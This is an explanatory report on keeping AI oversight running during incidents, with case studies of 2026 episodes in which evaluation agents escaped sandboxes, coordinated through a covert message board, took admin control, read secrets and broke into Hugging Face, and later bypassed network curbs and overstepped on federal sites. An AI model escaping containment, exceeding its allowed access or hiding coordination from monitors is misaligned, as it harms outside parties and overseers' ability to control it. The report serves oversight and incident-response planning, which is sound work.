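# Keeping AI oversight running and recovering after a serious AI incident

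## What continuity and recovery planning mean for AI oversight

A *continuity plan* sets out in advance how an organisation will keep its essential functions running, at least in reduced form, during a disruption such as a fire, a cyberattack or the sudden absence of half its staff. Governments, banks and utilities have long written such plans. AI oversight is a newer activity, which involves watching AI systems, testing them, stopping them when they misbehave and finding out why they did. Continuity planning matters for AI oversight because a serious AI incident can damage the oversight too. The people who read alerts may be unable to keep up, or the monitoring software may run on the servers that investigators have just switched off.

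An *agent* is an AI system that uses software tools to take actions towards completing a task. A *workload* is one computing job, such as an evaluation or a training run. Many training runs use *reinforcement learning*, which scores a model's attempts and strengthens the behaviour that scores high, so an agent may take many actions before any customer sees it. A *control incident* is an event in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that breach the limits its operator set. A *near-miss* is an event that could foreseeably have become an incident but did not.

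That last definition is wider than some in use. The City of San José's *AI Incident Response Plan*, a template for public agencies, has a "near harm" category that applies only when an outside factor prevented the harm and nobody had put that factor there for that purpose. It would therefore exclude cases where a reviewer catches an agent in time. The wider definition is better for continuity planning because it includes those cases, which show how often preventing harm depended on one reviewer.

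### The functions that have to keep running

A *critical oversight function* is a task that must keep running for people to be able to detect, stop, test or correct harmful AI behaviour. Five tasks meet this definition, and developers and states each need some version of all five.

| Function | At a developer | In a state | What follows if it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and alert review | Software flags suspicious actions and staff read the flags | Agencies receive incident reports and watch for attacks | Harm goes on unseen |
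| Power to stop a system | Staff can halt a workload or withdraw a model from service | An official can lawfully order a suspension | People see the harm and cannot end it |
| Evaluation | Teams test what a model can do and how it behaves | Public institutes run their own tests | Nobody can tell whether a repaired system is fit to restart |
| Investigation | Analysts preserve logs and reconstruct events | Regulators or police establish the facts | The cause stays unknown |
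| Outside supervision | Auditors and outside evaluators have access and a contact who answers | A regulator checks what the developer reports | The developer alone judges its own recovery |

People who work on agents would recognize much of this list. In the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of safety research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) include auditability, interruptibility and human oversight among ten principles for managing agents. They also made societal resilience, which covers incident response, a separate pillar of their agenda this year, arguing that the growing number of incidents shows prevention alone is not enough.

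### Continuity, recovery, and what exactly has recovered

The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) sets continuity rules for federal agencies. Its *Federal Continuity Directive* (2024) defines continuity as the "uninterrupted performance of essential functions" before, during and after a disruption, and recovery as the prioritised actions that return an organisation's processes to stability. Continuity keeps a function from ever fully stopping, rather than restoring it afterwards. A payroll office can stop and be restored later, but monitoring of running agents mostly can't, because a log that arrives a day late does not undo what an agent has already done.

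The *fallback* lies in between. It is a reduced or manual way of performing a function when the normal way is lost. An early bulletin from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists the usual fallbacks for computer systems: another site, other equipment, or people doing the work by hand.

A second distinction, which ordinary continuity plans can more easily ignore, is between restoring a service and restoring oversight of it. Suppose a developer shuts down an agent service after a control incident, rebuilds the servers and reopens on Thursday. The rebuild broke the feed to the alert reviewers, who don't get it back until Saturday. By the usual measure the service recovered on Thursday, but the agents ran unwatched for two days.

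San José's template lists "failed or broken human oversight protections" among the events that may trigger a response. It requires staff to test, validate and approve an affected system before it returns to use, and it calls for safeguards against a repeat. But it has no separate step for confirming that the people and tools overseeing the system are working again.

The remedy is to write oversight into the *restart conditions*, which are the evidence and approvals required before a halted activity may resume. An organisation can then use *staged recovery*, restoring activity in steps and taking each step only after stated checks have passed. For example, a developer might first restart a few workloads under full human review, and add more only after reviewers have kept up with the alerts for several days.

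### The parts of a continuity plan

The federal directive binds the US executive branch, while FEMA's *Continuity Guidance Circular* (2024) offers companies, states and charities a similar approach. The *Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems* (Swanson, Bowen and colleagues, 2010), a NIST publication usually cited as SP 800-34, covers computer systems. ISO 22301 is the international standard for business continuity management. All of these need some adapting to apply to AI oversight.

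Continuity planning starts with ranking functions, because no plan can keep all of them going. In the circular, FEMA asks whether an organisation must perform a function during the disruption or can defer it, and suggests sorting functions into tiers instead of one long list. A function's rank can also change with circumstances. Clearing snow, for example, is essential only in winter. Likewise, a developer can probably do without its evaluation team for a week while no workloads are running, but the team belongs in the top tier on the day someone proposes a restart. The power to stop a system belongs in that tier whenever anything is running. Investigators can postpone their analysis, but they need to save logs right away.

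For each function, the planner then maps the staff, equipment, information and sites it depends on, and sets deadlines. The *maximum tolerable downtime* is how long the function can be absent before the mission fails. The *recovery time objective* is the deadline for getting the function working again after it stops, and it must be shorter than the maximum tolerable downtime. NIST relates both to the *recovery point objective*, which is how much recent data the organisation can tolerate losing. For oversight, that data is evidence. If a developer copies its agent logs to separate storage every four hours, an incident could destroy up to four hours of logs, and those may be the ones an investigator needs. Bank supervisors already hold firms to recovery deadlines, but AI developers have to work out their own for monitoring.

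An order of succession lists who takes over a leadership post, and in what sequence. FEMA requires at least three successor positions for each post, listed by title and not by name, and wants one of them in a different place from the rest where possible. A separate delegation of authority sets out what a successor may do. It is a written grant that states the powers, their limits, whether the holder may pass them on, and when they begin and end. For AI oversight, a sensible delegation would let many people stop a workload at any hour but very few restart it.

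An alternate site is a place where an agency can work when it can't use its primary facility. A hot site is ready immediately. A warm site has basic equipment and, under the federal rules, must be operating within 12 hours of activation. A cold site has infrastructure but no staff or running systems. At any of these sites, the agency must be able to perform its essential functions for at least 30 days or until normal operations resume. Whenever possible, the site's power, telecommunications and internet access must be separate from the primary facility's. FEMA also warns agencies against relying on telework as their only option, because the outage that closes the office may also affect employees' homes.

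*Devolution* goes further, with a planned transfer of duties and legal authority to other staff or another site. Downtime can be near zero because the receiving staff are already in place. An agency may hand over some functions and keep others. A devolution plan needs both an active trigger, which is a leader's decision, and a passive trigger, which takes effect when no leader is available and events meet criteria set in the plan. For example, a developer might provide that if nobody at headquarters answers a top-severity alert within fifteen minutes, the duty officer in another city takes over the authority to stop the workload. Public bodies have less freedom to devolve their work. FEMA cautions in the circular that laws, licensing and liability may prevent state and local governments from devolving certain operations, so a regulator can't assume that a neighbouring agency may lawfully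 sign its orders.

*Reconstitution* is the return from emergency arrangements to normal or permanently changed operation. Work on it starts before any disruption, with plans, checklists and agreements, and continues alongside emergency operations after one. The directive requires a reconstitution manager and a team separate from the people running the essential functions, and recommends that the manager hold no other continuity role. A small oversight team may not have enough staff for this, but without the separation, the people running the response have to plan the restart as well, when they are already tired.

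Finally, an organisation needs exercises to find out whether any of the above is true. FEMA requires monthly tests of call lists, quarterly tests of alert procedures, and annual tests of recovery plans for critical systems. Every function in the most important class gets its own exercise each year, and the lesser mission functions get one every two years. San José asks for a tabletop exercise (a talked-through scenario) at least once a year. For AI oversight, an organisation has to halt a real workload, preferably on a day when the person who usually does this is away, because talking through a scenario will not show whether the stop command works.

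### One post, around the clock

FEMA requires rosters with a "sufficient number" of backup staff but gives no formula. A post that must be staffed at all times needs 168 hours of cover a week. A full-time employee is available for perhaps 34 hours a week on average, after leave, sickness and training, so the post needs about five full-time employees.

168 ÷ 34 ≈ 4.9

So one post needs about five people, who between them supply 170 hours. The slack is two hours a week.

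If illness, resignation or secondment to the investigation removes a third of the five-person team, an average of 3.3 people remain. They supply about 113 hours a week, which leaves the post empty for 55, unless they each work about 50 hours. They can do that for a week, but FEMA's 30-day minimum would require it for more than four weeks, during an incident, with more alerts than usual to read. To lose a third of the team and still fill the post at normal hours, the organisation needs to start with eight people.

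Larger teams have a similar problem. If a team of fifteen that fills three posts loses five people, the remaining ten can fill only two, with four hours to spare. It is better to decide beforehand which post would go unstaffed. The calculation is also optimistic, because it treats staff as interchangeable. If only two of the fifteen know how to halt a training run safely, losing those two matters more than losing any other five.

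### Two monitors are not always two

Organisations also protect a function by duplicating it. Take two monitors, each of which misses 5% of harmful events. If their misses are independent, the chance that both miss the same event is

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 0.25%.

Independence is doing all the work in that sum. A *common-cause failure* is one event or flaw that disables a system and its backup together, such as a lost network connection or a type of behaviour that neither monitor's training data covered. Suppose a tenth of each monitor's misses come from a cause they share. Then 0.5% of events get past both at a stroke, and the remaining 4.5% of misses on each side coincide only by chance:

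0.005 + (0.045 × 0.045) ≈ 0.0070, or about 0.7%.

Out of 10,000 harmful events, the pair now misses about 70 instead of 25. Adding a third monitor with the same weakness reduces that to about 51, and adding more copies can't bring it below 50. Keeping only two monitors but halving the shared fraction reduces it to about 48, so making the two monitors more different helps slightly more than adding a third copy.

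The figure of one tenth is an assumption for illustration. If half of the misses had a shared cause, the pair would miss about 256 events in 10,000, compared with 500 for one monitor alone.

### What AI adds

The shared fraction is a particular problem for AI oversight. If a developer builds its main monitor and its backup on the same model, both have the same blind spots, and a monitor built on the same model as the agents it watches may share the agents' blind spots. A developer's own decisions can also cause shared failures. If it suspends a model after an incident, every monitor that runs on that model stops too, just when people most want to know what the model did.

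Bengio and colleagues report that frontier developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI internally, including in safety evaluations, and that human operators may therefore struggle to understand and verify that oversight. They list verifying it as a research priority, so planners shouldn't assume that a reliable method is available.

The AI system under supervision may itself cause the outage and, unlike a flood, could deliberately target the backup site. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on consultations with more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts, who ranked possible security projects. They placed the study of attacks by AI systems on their own hosting infrastructure fifth for cost-effectiveness. Incident response frameworks and playbooks came third on that list, though they did not make the top ten for importance. This is a small group's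 judgement, but it suggests that such preparation is good value for its cost.

A 12-hour deadline is reasonable for reopening an office, but too long for restoring live monitoring of AI agents or the power to stop them. An agent that acts once every ten seconds takes 4,320 actions in 12 hours, and it may be one of hundreds. Only a hot arrangement or a passive software trigger is fast enough for these functions. The trigger halts a workload when its monitor stops sending signals, without waiting for someone to notice the failure.

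Responders also rely on AI to sort alerts, summarise logs and write repairs. In an invented example, 18,000 alerts arrive each day, an AI filter passes 2% of them to people, and one reviewer can handle 15 an hour. The filter leaves 360 alerts a day, which is enough work for one post staffed around the clock by about five people. If the filter fails, reviewing every alert takes 50 posts and nearly 250 staff. Any filter that removes 98% of alerts would give the same fifty-to-one ratio. San José's responders are to keep a paper notebook and printed contact lists in case their systems go down, which is sensible but would not replace the filter.

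People therefore usually can't take over everything the oversight software did, so a manual fallback has to reduce the amount of AI activity that needs oversight. Unlike a fire service, a developer can reduce this demand, by halting workloads until its staff can read all the remaining alerts. In the example above, it would have to stop about 98% of the activity. Halting internal training runs mostly causes delay and costs money. Halting is a weaker option when hospitals or banks depend on the service, and it stops being an option when the model's weights are already public, because the developer can't shut down copies that other people run.

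## OpenAI's response to the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI found out on 20 July that its own agents were the intruders.

The agents were attempting ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is now public. That estimate comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a review by the AI evaluator METR and the safety group Redwood Research.

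OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards it applies to customers' models, because they would have hidden what the models could do. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company also had no chain-of-thought monitoring on these evaluations. Such monitoring uses software to check a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, and OpenAI already used it on many training runs and most internal coding. The lack of monitoring is harder to defend than the lack of safeguards, because software that only reads a model's reasoning does not lower the model's score.

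### Warnings in May and June

In its technical report on the incident, released on 26 August, OpenAI traces the trouble back to May. On 12 May an agent in a training run used a shared internal service that supplied software packages to leave a note for other agents. Others found such notes and added their own, and the service became a message board. By 26 May agents had also reached the internet from runs where OpenAI had meant to block access. Around that time an internal team saw an agent using the board and saw instances of the forbidden access.

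On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about agents scanning OpenAI's internal network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the package service both as a message board and as a route through the network. The on-call staff then advised that the run did not need to stop. Responders did not discover until 5 July that agents had taken administrator control of the service on the evening before the alert and had held it since.

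The monitoring worked on 27 June, and the people who read the alert understood much of it, but they made the wrong decision. OpenAI does not explain why, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that its report gives none of its employees' reasoning. A plausible guess is that tracing the alert to ExploitGym reassured people when it should have worried them, because agents whose job is to break into software are supposed to scan things. Ramesh (2026), in *When the sandbox won't hold*, reports a related criticism from Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois. He thinks OpenAI relied on a judgement it made at the start of the test, and that staff should reconsider whether to continue the task each time an agent picks up a new capability.

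### The restart of 7 July

Late on 4 July, the volume of agent activity caused an outage of the package service. While restoring it the next day, responders noticed odd activity and opened a security incident at 19:50 UTC. They took the service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt copy was running by 01:16 on 6 July, less than five and a half hours later. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. Agents reached the public internet again at 00:06 on 8 July and had a new message board by that afternoon.

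As a service recovery, the response was good. The responders worked quickly, kept the evidence, closed the hole they had found and reported it to the vendor. The repair held against the first attempts to get past it, around midday on 6 July, when three requests to outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed. A restart check that only repeated those requests would also have passed.

When the service came back, the evaluations still had no monitor reading the agents' reasoning. In IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), the security specialist Jake Williams argues that the team knew agents were exploiting the service but failed to add monitoring that would catch them doing it again, which he calls "nothing short of negligence".

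Insofar as OpenAI defends itself, it says the leaders of the July response did not know about the message board or understand what the traffic between agents meant. That may well be true, but the internal team had seen the board in May, and on-call responders had identified it on 27 June, eight days before the shutdown. Neither finding reached the people deciding on the restart. OpenAI writes in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in its blog post of the same day it writes that they "should have".

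The restart was also large. According to METR, the ExploitGym experiments that OpenAI started on 8 July launched tens of thousands of agents, and further batches followed on 10 and 11 July. About 1,200 agents used the new board, and about 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face. If "tens of thousands" means 30,000, the board's users were 4% of the total. At that rate, a first batch of 300 would have contained about a dozen, or perhaps fewer, since agents in a small batch have less chance of noticing one another. A staged recovery could have caught them at that point if someone had been reading what the agents wrote.

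### Finding the intrusion through another one

OpenAI took eleven and a half days to realize what had happened. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, judges its monitoring inadequate because it never alerted the researchers running the evaluation. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its own data were safe.

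An alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July finally triggered the response. It concerned the agents' activity on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI says this activity played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone after 13 July, the discovery would probably have been made by Hugging Face, whose investigators already had the address of OpenAI's package service in their evidence.

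Responders began stopping ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes after the alert. In that time, the agents causing the emergency read 956 stored secrets and then took control of a host machine. The secrets included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool, although holding a sensor's credentials is some way short of switching it off.

Early on 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service and contacted the company. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to its own intrusion. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July in *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation* (OpenAI, 2026). Mowshowitz's earlier piece, *More on an internal OpenAI model hacking into HuggingFace*, gave OpenAI some credit for disclosing quickly, but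 pointed out that Hugging Face had by then reported the hack to the authorities, so OpenAI could hardly have kept quiet.

### Containment from 20 to 25 July

The second response was far broader than the first. Early on 20 July, responders disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. Later that day, they blocked ExploitGym from running at all and cut research workloads off from the package service, which they then permanently removed from that environment. They initially blocked outbound network access for all research workloads. They wiped and reinstalled the machines they knew the agents had compromised, and began rebuilding the entire affected cluster, including its database and storage.

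By 23 July, teams had reported that all workloads on the research model's family were shut down, and OpenAI had locked away the weights (the files of numbers that make up a trained model). On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and inference (running the model) for the research model and models derived from it.

On 29 July, six days after the model family was supposed to be off, OpenAI found one more saved version of a model from that family still running with little traffic and shut it down. A stop order covers only the copies that somebody has listed, so stopping every copy requires an inventory of running models.

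On 5 July the responders had repaired a service and let the activity resume. This time they reduced the activity until they could oversee what was left, and OpenAI accepted that research would slow down. To restart, each workload needs its own clearance, subject to limits on its environment and network access and to monitoring and review. OpenAI did not automatically clear even lower-risk cyber evaluations.

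### The revised incident-response protocol

OpenAI already had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* has a section on detecting, triaging and responding to critical safety incidents. The August report adds a protocol for misaligned behaviour by models. OpenAI lists most of these repairs under "changes made", but its descriptions show that several were unfinished.

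| Repair | What OpenAI describes | Status on 26 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Severity triggers | A list of behaviours that staff must escalate, with a set response for each level of severity | In development |
| Round-the-clock paging | Monitors notify security and research staff, with a goal of 30 minutes; the most severe alerts page someone at any hour | In use |
| 30-minute rule | Responders pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes of a page that the alert is false | In use for the most severe alerts |
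| Company-wide halt | A tool stops evaluations by workload, type of agent or task | In development |
| Automatic termination | Software ends an evaluation if nobody answers the page within a short period | In development |
| Decision rights | The protocol states who may pause activity, isolate systems, notify affected parties and approve restoration | Planned |

The 30-minute rule is the most important of these because it requires someone to justify letting a run continue, whereas in June someone had to justify stopping it. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* describes the rule as an automatic pause, but OpenAI's text makes people responsible for pausing, and the automatic version was still being built.

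Under the rule, responders on 19 July should have paused the activity by 12:33, because they were paged at 12:03 and had no proof of a false alarm. That was more than two hours before agents read the stored secrets at 14:43. Knowing what to pause would have been difficult, which is why the halting tool matters. Responders linked the alert to ExploitGym only later, so at 12:33 they might have hesitated or had to halt a great deal of unrelated work.

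The 27 June alert is a harder test of the rule. The responders knew the alert was real, understood the activity and judged it acceptable. If staff read "false positive" to include "real, but only part of the test", the rule would make no difference in a case like this. The severity triggers ought to close that gap, because OpenAI's examples include unauthorised coordination between agents in different runs, which is what the responders had found. But the triggers were still a draft in August.

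The design also allows a delay of up to an hour before anyone pauses anything, because a notification can take 30 minutes and the responders then have another 30. An hour is much better than eleven days, but it is long enough for agents to share what they have learned. On 8 July, more than 50 agents found the new board and sent over a thousand messages within a few hours of the first message.

The last row of the table is the most directly relevant to 7 July. Paged responders can already end an experiment, so the authority to stop one is fairly widely shared. By late August OpenAI had promised to decide who may approve a restart, but it had not publicly named a person or role.

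### Would the new monitoring have caught it?

OpenAI claims that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach if it had been running in July. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through its expanded safeguards, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face.

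These figures do not fit the first escape well. In OpenAI's own table of events, agents regained the internet at 00:06 on 8 July and first extracted secrets from Hugging Face at 04:38 on 11 July. An alert half an hour after agents regained access would have come 76 hours before the breach, and OpenAI would be unlikely to report a margin of 30 hours if it had been 76. The replay probably counts from a second escape, which OpenAI dates to the night of 9 July. If so, either the monitor raised no alert for roughly two days while agents were online and building a message board, or the replay left those days out.

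The claim is OpenAI's own retrospective estimate, and METR and Redwood did not check it. OpenAI says that during its investigation it used hindsight to make its monitor better at recognising the kinds of behaviour in this incident. If that work went into the deployed version, the replay tested the monitor on the same case that engineers had used to improve it. A replay of one incident also cannot show how often the monitor pages people with false alarms, and people who get many false alarms start to ignore them.

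An incident in September is better evidence because nobody knew in advance what the monitoring should find. A model in training reached the live internet, OpenAI's monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a responder began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still under way. This too is OpenAI's account of a single case.

Even if the claim is entirely correct, the monitor would only have paged someone. Two weeks before the break-in, a tool raised an alert and staff let the run continue. People working under June's rules might have done the same on 10 July, so the estimate applies to the monitor and the 30-minute rule together.

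### What outsiders could check

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood in while its own investigation was still under way. Three researchers spent six days on site instead of the planned two, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. Their terms covered the agents' behaviour but not the effectiveness of the safeguards, OpenAI's investigation or its planned repairs, and they did not see OpenAI's report before it was published. Their work therefore neither confirms nor refutes the company's account of its response.

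OpenAI's response shows how an incident can become harder to investigate. OpenAI contained the research model by locking it away, but the reviewers then couldn't question it or rerun it, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. OpenAI copied the message board's records on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator powers over the cluster that held them. METR thinks it unlikely that agents altered the records in any way that matters, but cannot rule it out.

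The three researchers also had far too much to read in six days. There were about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and the researchers had no practical alternative to giving most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that attacked Hugging Face. METR reports that these agents made errors its staff missed for some time, and that they tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. It also cannot rule out that they lied. Because the agents ran on a model under investigation, they may have shared its blind spots.

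They also depended on OpenAI in other ways. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free computing credit, and OpenAI had to lift filters that at first blocked the analysis. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information, though METR states that, except where its report notes otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR worried that its report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators. It says this affected some judgement calls in drafting and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions.

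*The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) calls the limits of the investigation "terrifying". The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR itself wants further investigation. METR asks for tools to search training data for earlier cases of the same behaviour, and ideally for experiments that remove parts of the data to see what changes. These would help to explain the model's behaviour, but not why the on-call staff let the run continue on 27 June or who approved the restart on 7 July.

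Public authorities may get further with those questions, because a court can order OpenAI's staff to testify, whereas they spoke to METR voluntarily and within agreed limits. Fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI in August asking for more detail, CyberScoop reports, and Alabama's followed with a subpoena. Others have asked the company to preserve internal documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has sued. His suit alleges that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI chose to run models it knew to be dangerous without enough supervision, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı*.

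## How OpenAI and Anthropic resumed work after their 2026 pauses

OpenAI's restart of 7 July 2026 failed within a day. After the company learned on 20 July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, it waited 39 days before restarting its largest training run, then had to stop again in September.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, stopped some of its work that summer after finding that Claude had got into real organisations' computers during tests. Both companies have described how they restarted, mostly after the fact and in their own words.

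### OpenAI's first restart

OpenAI paused only part of its work. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), the company first paused its most capable models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. That covers much of the work with agents, because an agent that can't run code or use tools can do little except write text.

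OpenAI first resumed running code in a more limited and secure way, a fallback it says it had working "fairly quickly". It then went through the workloads one at a time. Some restarted under the new controls, while others needed changes first.

Reviewing each workload separately is much safer than the blanket restart of 7 July, but it can miss connections between workloads. A reviewer who looked at each of the July runs separately could have approved all of them and still missed the message board they shared. OpenAI's other changes address this problem more directly. It removed shared services that might be vulnerable, reduced accounts' permanent permissions, and designed its network controls so that one compromised workload or supporting service can't by itself open a path to the internet or to other internal networks.

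OpenAI moved safety and alignment workloads to the new environments first. By 18 August it had yet to move many workloads, particularly those involving Astra, its next flagship model. On 7 August OpenAI had determined that Astra might have a critical level of hacking ability under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities.

That order makes sense because those workloads produce the evidence for deciding about all the others. But some safety work is dangerous to run. ExploitGym, the evaluation behind the July break-in, tested a dangerous capability, and a rule that put all safety research first would have put ExploitGym first too. OpenAI partly avoids this problem by applying its strictest security requirements to all cyber-related workloads, whatever their purpose.

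OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It used the time to strengthen its research environments, attack them to find weaknesses (*red-teaming*), and extend its monitoring to more workloads. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) fairly describes this as a pause in "some aspects" of training. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued after the two weeks while the largest run stayed on hold, and the company's researchers kept working with AI agents. OpenAI reported in September that by mid-August the median researcher, ranked by agent use, was using more than $600 of inference a day.

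OpenAI delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run so that it could first use smaller runs to see how the models behaved, check that the safeguards worked and gather more evidence of alignment. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives 28 August as the date the large run restarted, once the new safety and security requirements were in place. On 1 September OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs, so size alone didn't decide the order.

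Going from small runs to large ones is the core of a staged recovery, though small runs are poor at revealing rare behaviour. Suppose an agent tries to get past its controls in one attempt out of 10,000. A small run of 5,000 attempts has about a 39% chance of showing this even once:

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^5,000 ≈ 0.39.

A problem that occurs once in 10,000 attempts would appear about 100 times in a run of a million. So a small run with no problems is a reason to continue, but the monitoring on the large run has to be able to catch what the small one missed. The organisation also needs someone ready to stop the large run in its first hours.

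### What OpenAI required, and what it cost

OpenAI's conditions for restarting cover security, monitoring and alignment. The security conditions mostly require tighter network controls and stronger isolation for anything that runs code written by a model. OpenAI also uses its own models to keep testing those boundaries with simulated attacks.

The monitoring now covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, it covers all tool use. Detectors read the model's internal activity at each token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power and examine the agent's reasoning and full sequence of actions. The most serious alerts page staff, who then work under the 30-minute rule.

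OpenAI estimates that this costs roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored, although the figure varies a lot between workloads. If a developer spends 100 units of computing on running agents, it needs about 20 more to watch them. A developer that can't buy more computers has to run fewer agents:

100 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 83,

which is a reduction of about a sixth. If running the agents is all that limits the speed of a project, ten weeks of work now takes twelve, so over ten weeks the monitoring costs as much time as the August pause did. The real delay is probably smaller. Reinforcement learning also spends computing power on updating the model, which this estimate doesn't include. If only half of a project's compute goes to running agents, the ten weeks become eleven.

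That's a substantial cost, and it recurs with every run. It also suggests roughly how much the company was saving before July by not monitoring some runs with tools.

The alignment condition is the hardest to assess. OpenAI says it now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. But neither the post of 18 August nor *Path to Astra* states how much evidence was enough to restart the large run, so outsiders can't tell how demanding the test was.

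*Path to Astra* does publish some test results. OpenAI added decoys to the hardest ExploitGym tasks to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, attacked the decoys in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. This is encouraging, but OpenAI doesn't say how many tests it ran, and even no attacks in 100 tests would be compatible with a true rate of nearly 3%. OpenAI also built the test around an incident it already understood. It published these figures to support releasing Astra, four days after the large run had restarted, so they don't show what evidence the people who approved the restart had.

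### The second pause

On 20 September, 23 days after the large run restarted, a model in training found a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions. It used the gap to ask a public chatbot questions while trying to finish a search task. This did little damage for a control incident, but it showed that part of the new arrangement didn't work.

News reports disagree about the date of the incident. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*, a syndicated report, gives 2 September. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, which draws on OpenAI's incident report, gives 20 September. OpenAI's public account of 23 October, quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, confirms the later date, because it puts the resumption of training on 1 October,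 11 days after the pause began. A pause that started on 2 September would have lasted 29 days, so the earlier date is probably a typing error.

For this training, OpenAI had written a *safety case*, which is a structured argument that an activity is safe enough under stated conditions. Business Standard quotes two of its assumptions, that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was wrong, but the monitoring did raise an alert within 15 minutes.

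The run should have stopped automatically after the alert but didn't, and OpenAI says this led to confusion about whether it should have been stopped at all. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) rightly leads with the failed shutdown, because detecting a problem is of little use when nobody acts on it.

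In late August OpenAI was still building automatic termination, and its responders worked under the 30-minute rule. If this alert was in the most severe class, they missed that deadline by two hours. The new automation may have made them less likely to follow the rule, since a reviewer who expects software to stop a run and sees it still going may reasonably conclude that the software had classified it as harmless. The remedy is to instruct reviewers in writing to stop the run themselves whenever the automatic stop hasn't worked within, say, a minute.

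OpenAI stopped the affected run and later decided to pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported for the Associated Press that the decision came on 25 September. A few hours earlier, the company had disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which agents did more than it had asked on federal websites. In one, agents took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. OpenAI's own report attributes the pause to the gap in its network controls, although the timing makes it look as if those incidents caused it.

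The timing also affects how long the pause lasted. If OpenAI decided to widen the pause on 25 September, most of the paused work was idle for about six days, and the 11-day figure counts from when the company stopped a single run. If the wider pause began on 20 September, the company waited five days to announce it.

OpenAI made restarting conditional on checking that the gap was closed and on more red-teaming of the whole system. It also decided never to resume training the model involved, even though the training had already been penalising this behaviour correctly. This was stricter than repairing the environment and continuing, and it suggests that OpenAI did not trust the penalty alone to remove what the model had learned.

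### Testing containment with agents

OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its own services. Some agents used these to escape their *sandboxes* (isolated computing environments), reach the live internet and communicate across boundaries that should have kept them apart.

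The company says it repaired the weaknesses, tightened its network restrictions and reported the software flaws to the people responsible for the affected products. One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli's developers had corrected the fault in their source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but hadn't released a new version at the time. So anyone running the published version was still exposed.

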